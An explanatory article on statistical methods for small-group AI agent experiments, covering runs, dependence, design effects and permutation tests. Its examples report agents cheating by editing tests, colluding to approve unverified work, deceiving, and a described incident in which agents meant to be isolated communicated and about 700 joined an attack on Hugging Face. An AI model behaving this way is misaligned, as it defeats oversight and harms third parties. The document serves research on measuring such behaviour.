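# Statistical analysis of experiments on small groups of AI agents: few runs, dependent agents and rare misconduct

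## What does an experiment on a small group of AI agents measure?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that writes text in response to text, with tools that let it act, for example by reading files, running code or sending messages. Agents increasingly work in teams, and teammates can influence each other. To study this, researchers give a few agents a shared task, repeat it a number of times, and count how often agents break a rule. These studies typically look at cheating on a test, colluding to evade a check, and reporting or falsely accusing another agent. The result is usually a small table of counts. Researchers use statistical analysis to judge how much they can learn from those counts about the agents' behaviour in general, and how much of the pattern could be due to chance.

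### Agents, runs and seeds

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports an experiment with a typical design. Each team had three agents driven by the same language model and a fourth teammate whose messages the researchers had scripted. Every agent received its own short programming task with five automatic tests, the fifth of which contradicted the written instructions. One task required a function that recognises leap years, but its fifth test wrongly counted 1900 as a leap year. Honest code therefore failed that test, and an agent could pass all five only by editing the test file or by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. The agents took turns, one action at a time, and could read and post in a team chat, where the scripted teammate admitted to cheating, described an honest solution or stayed silent. The researchers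 ran 420 teams across seven models.

The chat makes this a group experiment. Other designs link the agents differently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave coding agents a shared file that listed the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) links agents through a shared resource in a survival game. Five agents choose from the same 12 paid jobs each round, and agents who solve the same job split the reward.

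A *run* is one complete execution of the group task from a fresh start, in which the agents have no memory or state from any other run. In the experiment of Ozer and colleagues, one team is one run. An *episode* is one round of the task inside a run, so a run of the survival game can have up to 30 episodes. (Ozer and colleagues use the word "episode" differently, for one agent's whole attempt at its task.)

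Runs are separate in the strict sense only if each one starts fresh. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and saved the histories of 45 pairs once both agents had begun to approve work without properly checking it. Cahyono then resumed each history several times, with the reward removed, one partner replaced or part of the memory deleted. Continuations of the same history are not separate runs because they share a past, and Cahyono therefore computes the uncertainty over histories.

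To repeat a run, researchers usually change the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in the environment or in the model's text generation. In the collusion tests in *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the seed determines the order in which agents speak, any random pattern of who can talk to whom, and the problem they face. Most of those tests used five seeds.

### Coding misconduct

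A *misconduct event* is an act that the experiment defines in advance as a violation. Some violations leave a trace that software can check without human judgement. Ozer and colleagues coded an agent as cheating if it had edited the test file or if its final code passed the contradictory test. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran ten agents in a simulated town for up to 15 days and counted punches, thefts and arson from the log of tool calls, excluding failed attempts.

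When a violation consists of words, the grader is now usually another language model. Such graders make mistakes, which matter more when what they look for is rare. Ozer and colleagues used two AI judges to code whether a cheating agent had called cheating normal practice. The judges agreed on 93% of the texts, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.52. Most texts contained no such claim, so the judges could agree on nearly all of them and still disagree on many of those in which at least one judge found the claim. In the simulated town that mixed four models, a classifier flagged 28 deceptions, and Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 of them against the town's records. The false alarms included truthful statements about thefts and arson that had happened.

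The definition of the event can change the result more than any statistical method. The town of Claude agents had no crimes at all, and also the most confirmed deceptions, 18. Nakamura and colleagues opened a secret channel between two agents in a cooperative task and looked for collusion both in what the agents did and in what they wrote. Judged by actions, 11 of 19 models moved towards collusion. Judged by conversation, 2 of 19 did. (The two thresholds differ, which explains part of the gap: any gain above zero counted for actions, and chance alone would put about half of the models above zero.)

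### The example

Every method below uses the same invented data, called "the example". An experimenter compares two models, A and B. Each model completes eight runs with five agents per run, and a software check identifies the agents that cheated.

| Agents who cheat, out of 5 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Run 7 | Run 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 40 |
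| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 40 |

The table lists runs from most to least cheating. The order has no other meaning, and run 1 of model A has no connection with run 1 of model B.

### Three meanings of a misconduct rate

Model A looks worse than model B, but how much worse depends on what "misconduct rate" means.

The *share of agents who ever cheat* is 30% for model A (12 of 40) and 2.5% for model B (1 of 40), a ratio of twelve to one. This share is the relevant measure for judging how much of a group's work to distrust, because it gives the chance that an agent picked at random from such a group has cheated.

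The *share of runs with any cheating* is 3 of 8 for model A and 1 of 8 for model B, so the ratio shrinks to three to one. An operator who considers a single incident a failure needs this number. It depends on group size and run length, since more agents with more time have more chances to commit a first violation. It also doesn't reflect severity, because a run with one cheat counts the same as a run with five.

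The *number of acts per agent-day, or per opportunity*, measures how much misconduct occurs for a given amount of exposure. It can't be calculated for the example, which records whether each agent cheated but not how often. In the simulated towns, most of the difference in total crimes comes from how long the agents lived. According to the Emergence team, whom IFLScience quotes, the town of Gemini agents accumulated 683 crimes, almost four times the 183 in the town of Grok agents. All ten Gemini agents survived the full 15 days, which makes 150 agent-days and about 4.6 crimes per agent-day. The Grok agents were all dead after about four days, so they had at most some 40 agent-days between them, which also makes 4.6 crimes per agent-day or slightly more. As a share of all actions, Akkil and colleagues give 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

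A rate per opportunity can mislead, depending on its denominator. Hansen and colleagues gave their agents a way to sabotage a job and found that one agent, in the competitive version of the game, used it in 8% of its actions. That is four acts of sabotage across all runs, by an agent that took only about 50 actions. The other four agents never did it, so the rate for the group is far lower. The percentage would also be the same whether the four acts came from four runs or one. Vaid's total of 20,111 agents needs similar care because it counts an agent once for every round, so 408 agents who worked for three rounds count as 1,224. A cheating rate over that total is a rate per agent per round, not the share of agents who ever cheat.

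Collusion complicates measurement further because it requires two agents. When Cahyono stopped the reward and replaced one member of a colluding pair, the remaining agent (GPT-6-Luna) still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts, while the newcomer never did. No run contained an episode of mutual acceptance, so the collusion rate was zero even though one agent in each pair broke the rule most of the time. Cahyono reports individual rule-breaking and collusion separately, along with the share of episodes and the share of runs that contain collusion.

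### Past runs and future runs

The statement "In these eight runs, 12 of model A's 40 agents cheated" describes only what happened in those runs, so it needs no error bar. It can be wrong only if some agents were misclassified, and an error bar for chance variation would not cover that. In Vaid's first experiment, for example, 22% of the submissions that the automatic detector flagged were honest. More runs would not have fixed this, so Vaid revised the detector and had blind readers (language models that did not know the experimental condition) confirm every flag.

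"Agents of model A cheat about 30% of the time in this setup" is a claim about future runs, so it needs an error bar. Krishnamachari's tutorial for engineers, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), treats a single run as one draw from the distribution that researchers want to know. Another eight runs of model A would give a different total, perhaps 4 of 40 or 20 of 40. Akkil and colleagues ran each of their towns several times and found that the broad pattern held while the numbers varied. Because they print one representative run per town, their crime counts describe only those runs, and they make no statistical claim about which model is better.

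Even the claim about future runs applies only to the same model version, instructions, tools and kind of task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction for tests in which a model answers a list of questions. According to ExecutiveGov, its publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones.

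### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

The *standard error* measures how far an average would typically be from the true value across repeats of the whole experiment. For a simple average, it equals the standard deviation of the observations (their typical distance from their mean) divided by the square root of the number of observations.

In model A's eight runs, the share of agents that cheated was 100%, 80% and 60% in three runs and 0% in the other five. The mean is 30% and the standard deviation is 42.8 percentage points, so the standard error is 42.8 / √8, or 15.1 points. This calculation treats each run as one observation, following Krishnamachari's advice to summarise each independent run by one number. Treating the 40 agents as the observations would be *pseudoreplication*, which means counting dependent observations as if they were independent.

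A *95% confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. The usual method is to take the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard error. With eight observations the multiple is 2.36, from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the standard deviation. For model A this gives 30 ± 36, or roughly −6% to 66%. The interval includes impossible negative cheating rates because the method assumes that averages scatter symmetrically around the true value, and eight values of which five are zero fit that assumption badly. Still, the interval is wide enough that eight runs leave open whether model A's agents cheat seldom or most of the time.

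The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. In one condition in Cahyono's data, agents lost points for accepting unverified work and received an audit message that named the violation. Among the 15 histories of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, collusion fell in six and stayed the same in nine. If the penalty and message had no effect, each of the six changes would be as likely to go up as down. The probability that all six would go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, which is below the 0.05 threshold many researchers use for significance. Because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the treatment does nothing, this result does not mean the treatment has a 97% chance of working.

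*Power* is the probability that a test will reach significance when an effect of a given size is real. With the model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, collusion fell in three histories and rose in none, so p was 2 × (1/2)³, or 0.25. This is the smallest p-value that three changes can give, and p can fall below 0.05 only with at least six changes. An experiment with low power will often miss a real effect, so a large p-value from such an experiment is weak evidence that two conditions are alike.

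### Dependent agents, few runs and rare events

All of model A's 12 cheating agents come from three runs. Such clustering is expected when agents share a channel, because an agent that reads about a teammate's cheat may copy it. Treating the 40 agents as 40 independent observations therefore overstates the evidence. Ozer and colleagues allowed for this dependence by computing their confidence intervals from whole teams.

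Counting runs instead of agents leaves eight observations per model. Many textbook formulas rely on large samples, and with small ones they can produce intervals like the one that reached below zero.

The remaining problem is with Model B, which had only one cheating agent in eight runs. Without that agent, the standard error would be exactly zero, as if eight runs without cheating were enough to prove that the model never cheats. But even if one run in ten contained cheating, a set of eight runs would have no cheating 43% of the time.

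## Why is one agent not one independent observation?

Two observations are independent when knowing one does not help to predict the other. Model A's agents are not independent in this sense. If we randomly pick one of the 12 agents who cheated and then one of its four teammates, the chance that the teammate also cheated is 79%, compared with 9% if we start from one of the 28 agents who did not cheat. Knowing what one agent in a run did therefore lets us guess fairly well what the other four did, so those four add much less information than four agents from four new runs would.

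### How agents in one run come to act alike

An incident in July 2026 shows several causes of dependence at once. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research later examined the records. They reported that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

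The most obvious cause of dependence between agents is a shared history. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, so an agent that joined the exchange reasoned from much the same material as the others. Agents can also copy one another directly. Greenblatt's summary (2026) describes one agent that worked out a method of attack, which hundreds of others were using within hours. Counting agents would give hundreds of violations, although they all stem from one discovery.

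Agents can also act alike without copying each other, because they all have the same opportunity. The agents that first looked for a way to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible by mistake, and they all used the same software server. In a small experiment, a test file that happens to be writable in one run gives all five agents in that run the same chance to cheat.

Agents in the same run can also be dependent because they share a randomly drawn problem. Many environments, including that of Nakamura and colleagues, make their random choices once per run, so all agents in the run face the same problem. If harder problems make cheating more attractive, a hard draw raises the chance of cheating for every agent in the run.

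An experimenter can't distinguish these causes from the counts alone. In each of Model A's three bad runs, cheating may have started with one agent and spread through the chat, or the problem drawn for that run may have invited cheating. The error bar is the same either way. Finding out why agents cheat together requires a different design, such as one with a scripted teammate, which Ozer and colleagues used.

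Dependence can also be negative. Suppose that agents can cheat only by taking a single answer key, so once one agent takes it, the others cannot cheat. If exactly one of the five agents cheats in each of eight runs, the total is 8 of 40, and exactly one agent will very likely cheat in the next run too. The usual formula for 40 independent agents gives a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, which is too large because the cheating rate is the same in every run. Weaker negative dependence is plausible wherever agents compete. In the survival game of Hansen and colleagues, for example, the split reward gives each agent a reason to avoid the jobs that others choose.

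### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The *intraclass correlation*, written r, is the correlation between the outcomes of two agents in the same run. For a yes-or-no outcome, it equals the chance that a teammate cheats if the first agent cheated, minus the chance that a teammate cheats if the first agent did not. For model A this is 79% minus 9%, or 0.70. The standard estimate is slightly higher, 0.73, because it accounts for the overall rate of 30% being estimated from the same eight runs.

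The standard estimate starts from an equivalent definition, in which r is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use it for repeated trials of the same question:

r = (variance between groups) / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

In model A's data only runs 2 and 3 contain both cheating and honest agents, so the variance within runs is small, 0.0625. The eight run shares (100%, 80%, 60% and five zeros) have a variance of 0.183. Part of that is just the scatter of individual agents, which adds 0.0625 / 5 = 0.0125 to the variance of a five-agent average. Subtracting it leaves 0.170 between runs, and r = 0.170 / (0.170 + 0.0625) = 0.73. (Mustahsan and colleagues skip the subtraction, which would give 0.75 here. With the 64 trials per question that they mostly ran, it hardly matters.)

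The next step is to work out what r does to an average. Let v be the variance of a single agent's outcome, which for a cheating probability p is p(1 − p). Two agents in the same run then have covariance rv. The sum over m agents in a run contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and dividing a sum by m divides its variance by m². Therefore

variance of the run's average = [mv + m(m − 1)rv] / m² = (v / m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

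If the agents were independent, the variance would be v / m. Clustering multiplies this variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor called the *design effect*. Averaging over several independent runs divides both variances by the number of runs, so the design effect stays the same. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, give this derivation for agents whose answers are right or wrong, and trace the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent agents that would give the same precision.

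For model A, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.73, or 3.9, so its 40 agents provide about as much information as 10 independent agents. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of 3.9, which is almost 2. Treating the 40 agents as independent gives a standard error of 7.2 percentage points and an interval from 16% to 44%. Doubling that standard error brings it close to the 15.1 points calculated from the eight run averages.

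| r | Design effect, 5 agents per run | Effective size of 8 runs (40 agents) | Design effect, 50 agents per run | Effective size of 8 runs (400 agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 1.2 | 33 | 3.5 | 116 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 29 | 5.9 | 68 |
| 0.73 | 3.9 | 10 | 36.8 | 11 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 8 | 50.0 | 8 |

A correlation that is harmless in groups of five can be serious in groups of fifty. As groups grow, the effective number of agents per run approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which is 1.4 for model A (r = 0.73). Negative correlations push the design effect below 1. The lowest possible correlation in a group of m agents is −1 / (m − 1), or −0.25 for five agents, as in the example of the single answer key.

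Model B's r of exactly zero is uninformative, because any data set of equal-sized runs with a single cheating agent gives zero. There is no second cheat that could fall in the same run or a different one. Model A's estimate of 0.73 is also rough, and would have been 0.60 if its first run had had no cheating. The design effect is therefore more useful for explaining why counting agents as independent observations overstates the evidence than for correcting an error bar afterwards. Calculating the error bar from the run averages accounts for the dependence without an estimate of r.

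### The controlled-clone experiment

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested whether copies of one model remain comparable once they have talked to each other. Each run had eight copies of Qwen3-122B with identical instructions and settings. The agents had to divide a budget among five purposes. The budget was a $10 million community grant in one scenario (Greenfield) and $5 million for introducing AI at a manufacturing firm in the other (Riverton). Half of the agents received a private brief that favoured one set of priorities, and the other half received a brief that favoured a different set.

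In the interaction condition, the agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds within two separate groups. In the comparison condition, they received the same briefs but never talked. Before and after, every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. The researchers added up the absolute changes in an agent's five trait scores and called the sum its drift. They averaged the drift of the eight agents, so each run produced one number. Each scenario had eight runs with interaction and five without.

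In Greenfield, average drift was 1.68 with interaction and 0.76 without it. In Riverton, it was 1.63 with interaction and 0.71 without it. The differences, 0.917 and 0.912 units, amount to about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. An exact permutation test, which compares the observed difference with those under every possible reassignment of runs to conditions, gave p = 0.0008 for Greenfield and 0.0039 for Riverton. In Greenfield, every run with interaction drifted more than every run without it. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with random sampling switched off, the differences grew to 1.23 and 1.09, so the effect did not come from random variation in how the model fills in questionnaires.

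Other models varied a good deal. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the differences were 1.65 and 1.29, and with GPT-4.1-mini only 0.11 and 0.00.

So interaction changes the agents, at least in most of these models, but the evidence that it makes them dependent on each other is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a further condition, each agent wrote as many texts as in the interaction condition, but alone. These solitary agents drifted by 1.45 and 1.43 units, about three quarters of the increase that interaction produced. The remaining gaps of 0.23 and 0.20 could be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the drift thus seems to come from each agent generating a long history, which does not make it dependent on the others.

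A change in the average is also compatible with full independence. If talking had raised the drift of every agent in every run by exactly 0.92, two agents from the same run would be no more alike than before. The intraclass correlation measures that likeness, and Zheng and colleagues found small values:

| Scenario | Condition | Runs | r | Design effect | Agents | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
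| Greenfield | Interaction | 8 | −0.079 | 1.00 | 64 | 64 |
| Greenfield | No interaction | 5 | 0.129 | 1.91 | 40 | 21 |
| Riverton | Interaction | 8 | 0.034 | 1.24 | 64 | 52 |
| Riverton | No interaction | 5 | 0.043 | 1.30 | 40 | 31 |

The largest correlation, which gives the design effect of 1.91 that the paper highlights, came from agents who never interacted. In both scenarios, the correlation was lower with interaction than without. Zheng and colleagues set the design effect to 1 for the one negative correlation. With only five or eight runs, chance alone can produce correlations of this size in either direction, so we can't tell from these four values whether the agents were dependent.

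The agents' own words are better evidence of mutual influence. Every five rounds, the researchers privately asked the agents for their views and measured how much vocabulary each pair shared. In Greenfield, vocabulary overlap was higher within groups than between them, by 0.059 at round 5 and 0.087 at round 30, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The solitary agents showed no such growth. Zheng and colleagues note that some of this is only vocabulary that agents pick up from their conversation partners.

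They conclude that each interacting population counts as one replicate. The design of such experiments is enough to justify this, although the drift does not establish it. When agents can affect each other, a low correlation on one outcome does not guarantee a low correlation on another. For example, misconduct that one agent can start and others can copy may cluster far more strongly than answers to a personality questionnaire.

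### Effective team size

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured much higher correlations among agents answering the same question. Teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small models with seven or eight billion parameters, answered two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions and one set of mathematical word problems. Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before revising, it saw the other agents' answers in the debate condition, only its own earlier answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

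The main measure of effective team size is the diversity of answers, which is 1 if all 30 agents agree and 30 if they all give different answers. Thirty debating agents scored 1.1 and 1.2 on the multiple-choice sets and 1.8 on the word problems. Agents that only reconsidered their own answers scored 6.1 on the word problems, so reading each other's answers removed most of the diversity.

Misconduct is a yes-or-no outcome, so the closer parallel is the correlation between agents in whether they were right or wrong. On the word problems, this correlation was 0.69 with self-correction and 0.91 with debate. By the design-effect formula, 30 agents are equivalent to 1.4 and 1.1 independent ones, respectively. The self-correcting agents gave many different answers, but they tended to be wrong on the same problems.

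Much of this correlation existed before any agent had seen another's answer. In the first round of the multiple-choice sets, r was 0.96 and 0.92, because all agents in a team faced the same question and tended to succeed or fail together. To isolate the effect of communication, Bertalanič and Fortuna removed the correlation explained by question difficulty. On one set, the remaining correlation was 0.74 for debate, 0.33 for self-correction and 0.04 for the placebo, which is good evidence that debate itself creates dependence.

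On the other set, the corrected values were 0.50, −0.15 and −0.23. The negative values are not evidence that agents avoided each other's answers, because thirty interchangeable agents cannot have a correlation below −1/29, or about −0.03. The correction uses difficulty measured in the first round, so it can overshoot if the agents' accuracy changes afterwards.

The study also models how r changes as teams grow, using r = cN^(−β), where N is the number of agents and c and β are constants to estimate. In debates β was close to zero, so r hardly fell as agents joined, and effective team size had an upper limit of 1/c, between 1.2 and 1.8 agents. For the main model, estimates from teams of two, three and five agents predicted the results of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. Mixing three families of models raised the effective size of a 30-agent debate on the word problems only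 from 1.8 to 2.3.

All of these tasks have a single correct answer and none involves tools or misconduct, so the numbers don't carry over to cheating. The ceiling still applies to cheating wherever r stays roughly constant as the group grows.

### One group of 1,200 agents

The ceiling matters most when a single group is very large. In the July incident, about 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack. If the agents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 56% to 61%. We couldn't use this narrow interval to predict how many agents would join in the next such group.

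Even a weak correlation of 0.05 gives a group of this size a design effect of 61, so 1,200 agents provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones. At model A's correlation of 0.73, they provide less than two independent agents would. Nobody can tell which value is right, because estimating r requires comparing groups and there was only one. In another group, the agents might never find a way to communicate, or the one agent that devised the method of attack might fail, and the share could then be close to zero.

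The percentage also changes with the denominator. The 1,200 are the agents that found and used the channel, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The 700 are at most a few per cent of all agents. Neither percentage estimates what an agent would do in general, because both depend on how this one group developed.

### Pseudoreplication

The term *pseudoreplication* comes from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defines it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment is not replicated, even if there are many samples, or when the replicates are not statistically independent.

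In Hurlbert's main example, a researcher wants to know whether leaves at the bottom of a lake rot faster at a depth of one metre than at ten. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significant difference between the two sets of bags shows that the two spots differ, but not that the depths do, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. In an experiment on AI agents, the bags correspond to agents and the spots to runs.

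It is fine to put eight bags in one place or five agents in one run. According to Hurlbert, the error is to pair a design with an analysis that does not suit it. Trained scientists often made this error. Hurlbert found it in 27% of the 176 experimental studies he reviewed, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

*Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993), which looks back on Hurlbert's earlier paper, lists the three most common forms of pseudoreplication as simple, temporal and sacrificial. All three can occur in experiments with agents. Comparing two models using one run each, with the agents as the sample, is simple pseudoreplication. Counting successive episodes of one run as separate observations is temporal pseudoreplication. Sacrificial pseudoreplication is pooling the agents from several proper runs, as in the comparison of "12 of 40" with "1 of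 40". The name fits because pooling discards the information about how much the runs differ.

Hurlbert pointed out in a later reply to critics that valid tests exist for certain experiments whose treatments have no replicates. These tests need their own justification, and having a large number of agents does not provide it.

### When runs depend on each other

Counting runs instead of agents helps only if the runs are independent, and several common practices undermine that.

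Runs often share a scenario. Mustahsan and colleagues gave agents each question repeatedly, usually 64 times, and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 between trials of the same question, depending on the model and the benchmark. At those values, 64 trials of one question give about as much information about average performance on such questions as one to three trials on different questions. Similarly, eight runs of a single cheating scenario can show how often model A cheats in that scenario, but for a claim about scenarios of that kind they are closer to one observation than to eight.

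Testing more models does not increase the number of independent tasks. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026), a study of attacks on agents that use tools, had only three tasks that fully suited its main test. Running four models on them would have produced 12 results, but Corll warns against reporting a sample of 12, because results on the same task share its structure and difficulty. For a claim about tasks of this kind, the sample size is three, though the 12 results can still show how the four models compare on these three tasks. Corll therefore asks researchers to state which unit they treat as independent.

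Several runs that reuse a seed can amount to a single observation. For one of their control conditions, Zheng and colleagues ran the budget question three times with random sampling switched off, and all three runs returned identical answers. The second and third runs add no information, although the results look perfectly consistent. Partial repeats are harder to notice. If a seed determines the problem that a group faces, then twenty runs over five seeds cover only five problems. Using the same seeds for two different models is fine, and can make the comparison more precise, as long as the analysis pairs runs that share a seed.

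Memory can carry over from one run to another, sometimes deliberately, as in Cahyono's continuations of a saved history. Accidental carryover is more dangerous. It can happen when nobody deletes a notes file or when a server keeps what earlier agents stored on it. If the agents in run 2 can read how the agents in run 1 cheated, the two runs form one long run.

The model may change during an experiment. Companies update models without changing their names, and the runs before an update then share a model version that later runs don't. In the clone experiment, the records for one of the DeepSeek models list "deepseek-chat" for the runs with interaction and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the runs without. The exact versions are unknown, so a difference between the two conditions may come from the model rather than the interaction. Zheng and colleagues disclose this and do not treat the comparison as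 one between identical versions.

Hurlbert recommends interspersing treatments to protect against events that occur midway through an experiment. An experimenter who completes all runs of model A before starting model B cannot separate the effect of the model from that of anything that changed in between, such as an update. Alternating between the models puts runs of both before and after the update.

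### Agents who never interact

Agents that cannot exchange messages or see each other's work can be counted as separate observations only if everything that varies from run to run also varies from agent to agent. When each agent has its own problem, seed, files and copy of the environment, a "run" of five agents is five runs of one agent each, and 40 such agents are 40 observations.

Agents are often not independent because they share a scenario. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, the agents' correctness correlated at 0.96 before they had seen any teammate's answers. Agents who answer the same question separately still count as independent if the claim is only about that question, because every possible repeat would use the same question. If the claim is about questions in general, they form a cluster.

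Isolation may also fail unnoticed. OpenAI intended its agents to work separately, but 1,200 of them ended up in contact through a shared server. A researcher who counts each agent as an independent observation should therefore check the logs for contact and not rely on the design alone.

When it is unclear whether agents are independent, counting runs as the observations has little downside. Farrar's glossary entry *Pseudoreplication* lists two common remedies: averaging the observations within each unit, or fitting a mixed-effects model, a regression that treats the differences between runs as random. Farrar adds that averaging loses information and statistical power.

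When agents are independent and runs are of equal size, estimating an overall rate from run averages instead of individual agents loses little precision. The standard error from eight run averages is about the same as the one from 40 agents. Only the multiplier for a 95% interval changes, from 2.02 to 2.36, which makes the interval about 17% wider. Treating dependent agents as independent causes a much larger error. For model A, counting agents gives a margin of error of 14 percentage points, while using run averages gives 36.

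## What can be tested with only a handful of runs?

The simplest sound analysis reduces each run to one number and then compares runs, which accounts for the dependence between agents in the same run. In the example, this number is the percentage of a run's five agents that cheated. The 80 agents become 16 observations: 100%, 80%, 60% and five zeros for model A, and 20% and seven zeros for model B.

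The same approach works for much larger groups. Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, ran a 30-day simulation of a technology forum 30 times. They reduced each run to a few figures, such as the number of users and the average toxicity, and compared the 30 runs with 30 months of a real forum. The sample size was 30 because each run, with all its posts, counted as one observation. They note that nearly all such studies report a single run.

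Researchers should choose the number before they see the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. If the experimenter in the example had recorded only whether each run contained any cheating, the comparison would be 3 of 8 runs against 1 of 8, and Fisher's exact test (explained below) would give p = 0.57. Using the share of agents that cheated gives p = 0.20.

### Three tests of the example

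All three of the following tests ask how surprising the data would be if models A and B behaved alike.

*Fisher's exact test on agents* does not account for which run each agent was in. Of the 80 agents, 13 cheated. If the model made no difference, these 13 would be a random draw from the 80, and the chance that 12 or more of them belong to model A would be 0.00075. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives p = 0.0015.

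*Welch's t-test on run averages* divides the difference between the two models' averages by its standard error. The difference is 30% minus 2.5%, or 27.5 percentage points. The variances of the run shares are 0.183 for model A and 0.005 for model B, so the standard error is √(0.183/8 + 0.005/8), or 15.3 points. The ratio is 1.79, which gives p = 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −8 to 63 points.

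*The exact permutation test on runs* can be done with cards. Each of the 16 run results goes on a card, and eight cards are dealt to group A. There are 12,870 possible deals, and the p-value is the share that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. In the experiment, group A had 12 cheating agents. A group that lacks any of the three worst runs can have at most 10 (5 + 4 + 1), so a deal produces a large enough difference only if all three are in the same group. If they are in group A, its other five cards come from the remaining 13, which gives 1,287 deals. Another 1,287 deals put all three in group B. The p-value is therefore 2,574 / 12,870, or 0.20.

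| Test | What it counts as one observation | p | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | An agent | 0.0015 | Agents are independent |
| Welch's t-test | A run | 0.11 | Runs are independent, and their averages scatter roughly normally |
| Exact permutation test | A run | 0.20 | Runs are independent, and would be interchangeable if the models behaved alike |

### Why the answers differ

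Fisher's test is also a permutation test, but it shuffles individual agents rather than whole runs. This scatters the cheating agents, so a shuffle hardly ever puts 12 of the 13 on the same side. Such a result is common when cheating agents come in blocks of five, four and three. The test is correct for agents that act independently, but the agents in the example do not.

This effect can be large in real data. In one hospital trial, six wards stopped their weekend allied health services one at a time, in random order, and researchers recorded how long patients stayed. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, permuted the order of the wards, which was the only thing the trial had randomised. With 720 possible orders, a simple comparison of average stays gave a one-sided p-value of 0.083. When they instead permuted the months or wards of individual patients, the p-value was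 zero to four decimal places.

The difference between 0.11 and 0.20 has another cause. Welch's test relies on the t distribution, which is accurate when the results are roughly normal or there are many runs. Model A's results are far from normal, and eight runs are too few to make up for that. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, estimates that the usual t interval for the mean of a strongly skewed (exponential) population needs about 5,000 observations before its error rate on each side is within 10% of the intended rate.

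The permutation test doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution. Its p-value here is 0.20 because, if the models behaved alike, three bad runs would all come from the same model one time in five. The p-value would still be 0.20 if all 15 agents in those runs had cheated. Of the three answers for this example, 0.20 is the most defensible. These 16 runs are weak evidence of a difference between the models, but they don't show that the models are alike.

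### Permutation without random assignment

The best-known permutation argument comes from an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A lady said that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served all eight in random order. There are 70 possible orders, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of identifying all the cups. This holds however the lady guesses, because Fisher randomized the order. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) uses the experiment to distinguish two kinds of test.

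Nobody randomly assigns runs to models, because each run belongs to one model from the start. Fisher also considered a case without random assignment, in which he compared the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. If both groups are random samples and the two populations have the same distribution of heights, every way of dividing the 200 heights into two groups of 100 is equally likely. Hemerik and Goeman point out that this justification comes from random sampling, not random assignment.

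For AI agents, the argument requires that runs are independent and that nothing except the model differs systematically between the two sets. A software update or a busier server during model B's runs would violate the second condition. Zhang and Zhao call a test without physical randomisation a "quasi-randomization test". The arithmetic is the same as for a randomization test, but the conclusion is less secure because the researchers may have overlooked a difference between the sets.

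An experimenter can remove much of this weakness by preparing 16 slots, each with its own seed, machine and starting time, and randomly assigning eight of them to model A. Chance then determines which model gets the harder problems or the slower server. Krishnamachari similarly recommends shuffling the order of trials in experiments on computer systems.

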